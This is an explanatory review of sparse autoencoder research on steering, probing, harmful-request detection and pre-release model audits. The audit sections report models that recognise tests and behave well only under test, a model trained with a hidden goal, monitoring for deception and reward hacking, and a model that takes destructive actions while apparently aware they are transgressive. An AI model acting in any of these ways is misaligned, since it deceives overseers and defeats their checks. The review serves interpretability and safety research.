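*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In concept detection, a method scores passages for the presence of a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In steering, it must make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. The concepts, 500 for each of four layers, came from automatically written labels of SAE latents. Methods that need training data could use 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

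The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it addressed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0.

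| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
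| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

SAEs did badly on both tasks, but the table also shows that success at one task implies little about success at the other. The linear probe was nearly the best method for detection but one of the worst for steering. Choosing latents with the labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. Counting words, which uses no activations, beat the labelled latents at detection by a wide margin.

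Prompting steered the model best without any account of its internals, so the ranking does not measure faithfulness. A latent can also score low because its label is bad. Wu and colleagues say the automatic labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this partly explains the poor results.

### Better labels for the same kind of latents

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether better labels would help. They kept to public SAEs for Gemma-2-9B but changed the procedure in several ways.

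- **Labels:** They matched latents to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. Their matching score penalised false alarms heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, each false alarm counted about ten times as much as a missed post.
- **Selection:** They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little estimated effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches.
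- **Strength:** They chose a steering strength for each latent from 20 options, using 20 responses per option. They describe AxBench as using one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept, so this may be a smaller change than it seems.
- **Intervention:** They set the latent to a fixed value, whereas AxBench added a multiple of its direction.

On several of the 11 forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model. The latents still did worse than prompting. The researchers tuned the method on seven forums at one layer, and it also worked at a second layer that they hadn't used for tuning.

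The comparison with LoRA is uneven because LoRA's scores come from AxBench's own concepts, while the new method could use topics that the SAE represented well. Prompting also improved with the new labels, possibly because they were simpler, and LoRA might have improved with them too.

The filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, which is the more interesting result for faithfulness. Latents chosen because they were active on a topic usually pushed the model towards that topic. Guo and colleagues found activity to be a poor guide to effects, but they measured effects on specific answers, which is a much stricter test than whether a reply mentions baseball somewhere. The steering result supports the labels as descriptions of what the latents' directions can do, but it doesn't show that the model uses those directions in the same way when nobody intervenes. Jørgensen and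 Hansen themselves call steering a form of controlled damage.

### Sparse probes in difficult conditions

If latents match the model's concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should need less data and be less easily misled than one built from raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. It compared probes trained on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes with five ordinary kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, trained on the raw activations.

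They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods would help someone who picks the method that does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes gave no average improvement with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when up to half the training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, such as when they were in another language.

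An earlier study at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline could produce one. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, they won on 19.6%. This fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt.

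These results are stronger evidence against using SAEs for classification than against any particular latent. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for a task of practical importance, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They expected sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with few latents should be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

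The probes' training set contained 4,046 prompts, some of them disguised with jailbreaks. The 3,850 test prompts came from other data sets and used jailbreaks absent from training. Both sets also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 out of 1 on the unfamiliar prompts. Single latents did clearly worse. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they lost more accuracy on the unfamiliar prompts than the linear probe did. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

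Another test gives more direct evidence about faithfulness. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, but almost the same on familiar prompts. The SAE's reconstruction had therefore lost information about harmful intent.

Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons why the sparse probes failed, including that the SAE may have missed the relevant concepts or that the model may have no simple variable for harmful intent. In the second case, the latents could be accurate and still make a poor detector. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used latents to find and remove misleading patterns in the data, which helped the linear probe. The team still lowered the priority of SAE research, citing this result, other negative findings and the shortage of convincing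 successes.

### Discoveries made from latents

Latents have been more useful for finding problems nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have separated the two sets without detecting harm.

Kantamneni and colleagues describe three more cases.

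| What the latent suggested | How they checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A latent for "living room" responds only to English | Translated the phrase into 15 languages | Most active in English, inactive in French |
| Many sentences labelled grammatical are not | Took a majority vote of three language models on 1,000 sentences | The vote disagreed with 25% of the labels |
| Punctuation gives away which texts an AI wrote | Compared the last tokens of the texts | AI texts more often ended in a full stop, human ones in a space |

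The first case explains a failure. This latent alone scored 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 on French ones. The researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the failure, but the other languages were a new test of it. The other two cases are discoveries about data sets, not about how the model works, and logistic regression on the raw activations also led to both. SAEs mainly made the search more convenient, because their latents already had labels.

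Labels can also mislead such a search. One latent recognised Italian places almost perfectly (0.989) but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Kantamneni and colleagues looked at the best latent for each task and described some of the interesting ones, so these cases don't show how often a latent leads to a real discovery.

### Audits of new models

AI developers have begun to use interpretability methods to assess models before release. The best check on these methods is an audit in which somebody already knows what they should find. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a 2025 study in which some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. The paper lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

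Researchers have no known correct explanation of a real model's behaviour against which to check their own. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE latents did no better.

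This intervention revealed something that the ordinary tests had missed, and it did not require a detailed explanation of how the model recognises tests. But Google DeepMind warns that it is hard to tell whether such a change in behaviour comes from suppressing the recognition or from side effects. Subtracting random vectors of the same size, as a comparison, would help to distinguish the two.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company used attribution graphs and SAE latents to investigate particular behaviours. The company again suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested, then measured misalignment, deception and knowledge of biology. The biology test is useful because it can reveal general damage from the intervention.

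Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, has a section on the model's internals that covers destructive actions, attempts to cover up wrongdoing and large-scale monitoring during training. *Section 4b*, from a third-party digest of the card, describes an automated system that sampled training transcripts using latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same digest, adds that Anthropic used gradients to identify latents that affected the model's behaviour. An effect on behaviour is a better basis for an explanation than activity alone.

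In a later assessment, of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware of doing something transgressive. An active latent is not enough evidence of such awareness. A latent labelled "security bypass" might be active because the text describes a security bypass, whether or not the model regards it as transgressive. Showing awareness would require interventions with matched controls.

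### What faithfulness is for

Researchers disagree about what these results mean for the field's aims. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It recommends choosing a proxy task and trying the simplest methods first. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger safety goal. The team thinks researchers should judge even ambitious projects by their results on such tasks, not by how closely a dictionary reconstructs activations.

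On this view, faithfulness is a means to practical ends, so an explanation only needs to be accurate enough for the job. Partial understanding was enough to suppress Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. Practical tasks can still test understanding. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model answer harmful requests. The team also acknowledges that proxies can mislead. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

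*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal statement by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends full understanding as the goal. It argues that outputs may not reveal whether a model is scheming, and that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it will stop working on future models. Faithfulness therefore matters in itself, because a faithful explanation should hold up in situations nobody has tested.

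The essay proposes measuring progress with increasingly strict tests, such as causal scrubbing or replacing activations with values predicted from their written explanations. According to the essay, every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests available. One critic replies that a person could never hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that self-repair and components that oppose the right answer make even approximate guarantees hard to obtain. Another reader defends the ambitious goal, arguing that developers who train against a simple warning signal may teach models to hide it, while deeper understanding could help developers correct the underlying problem.
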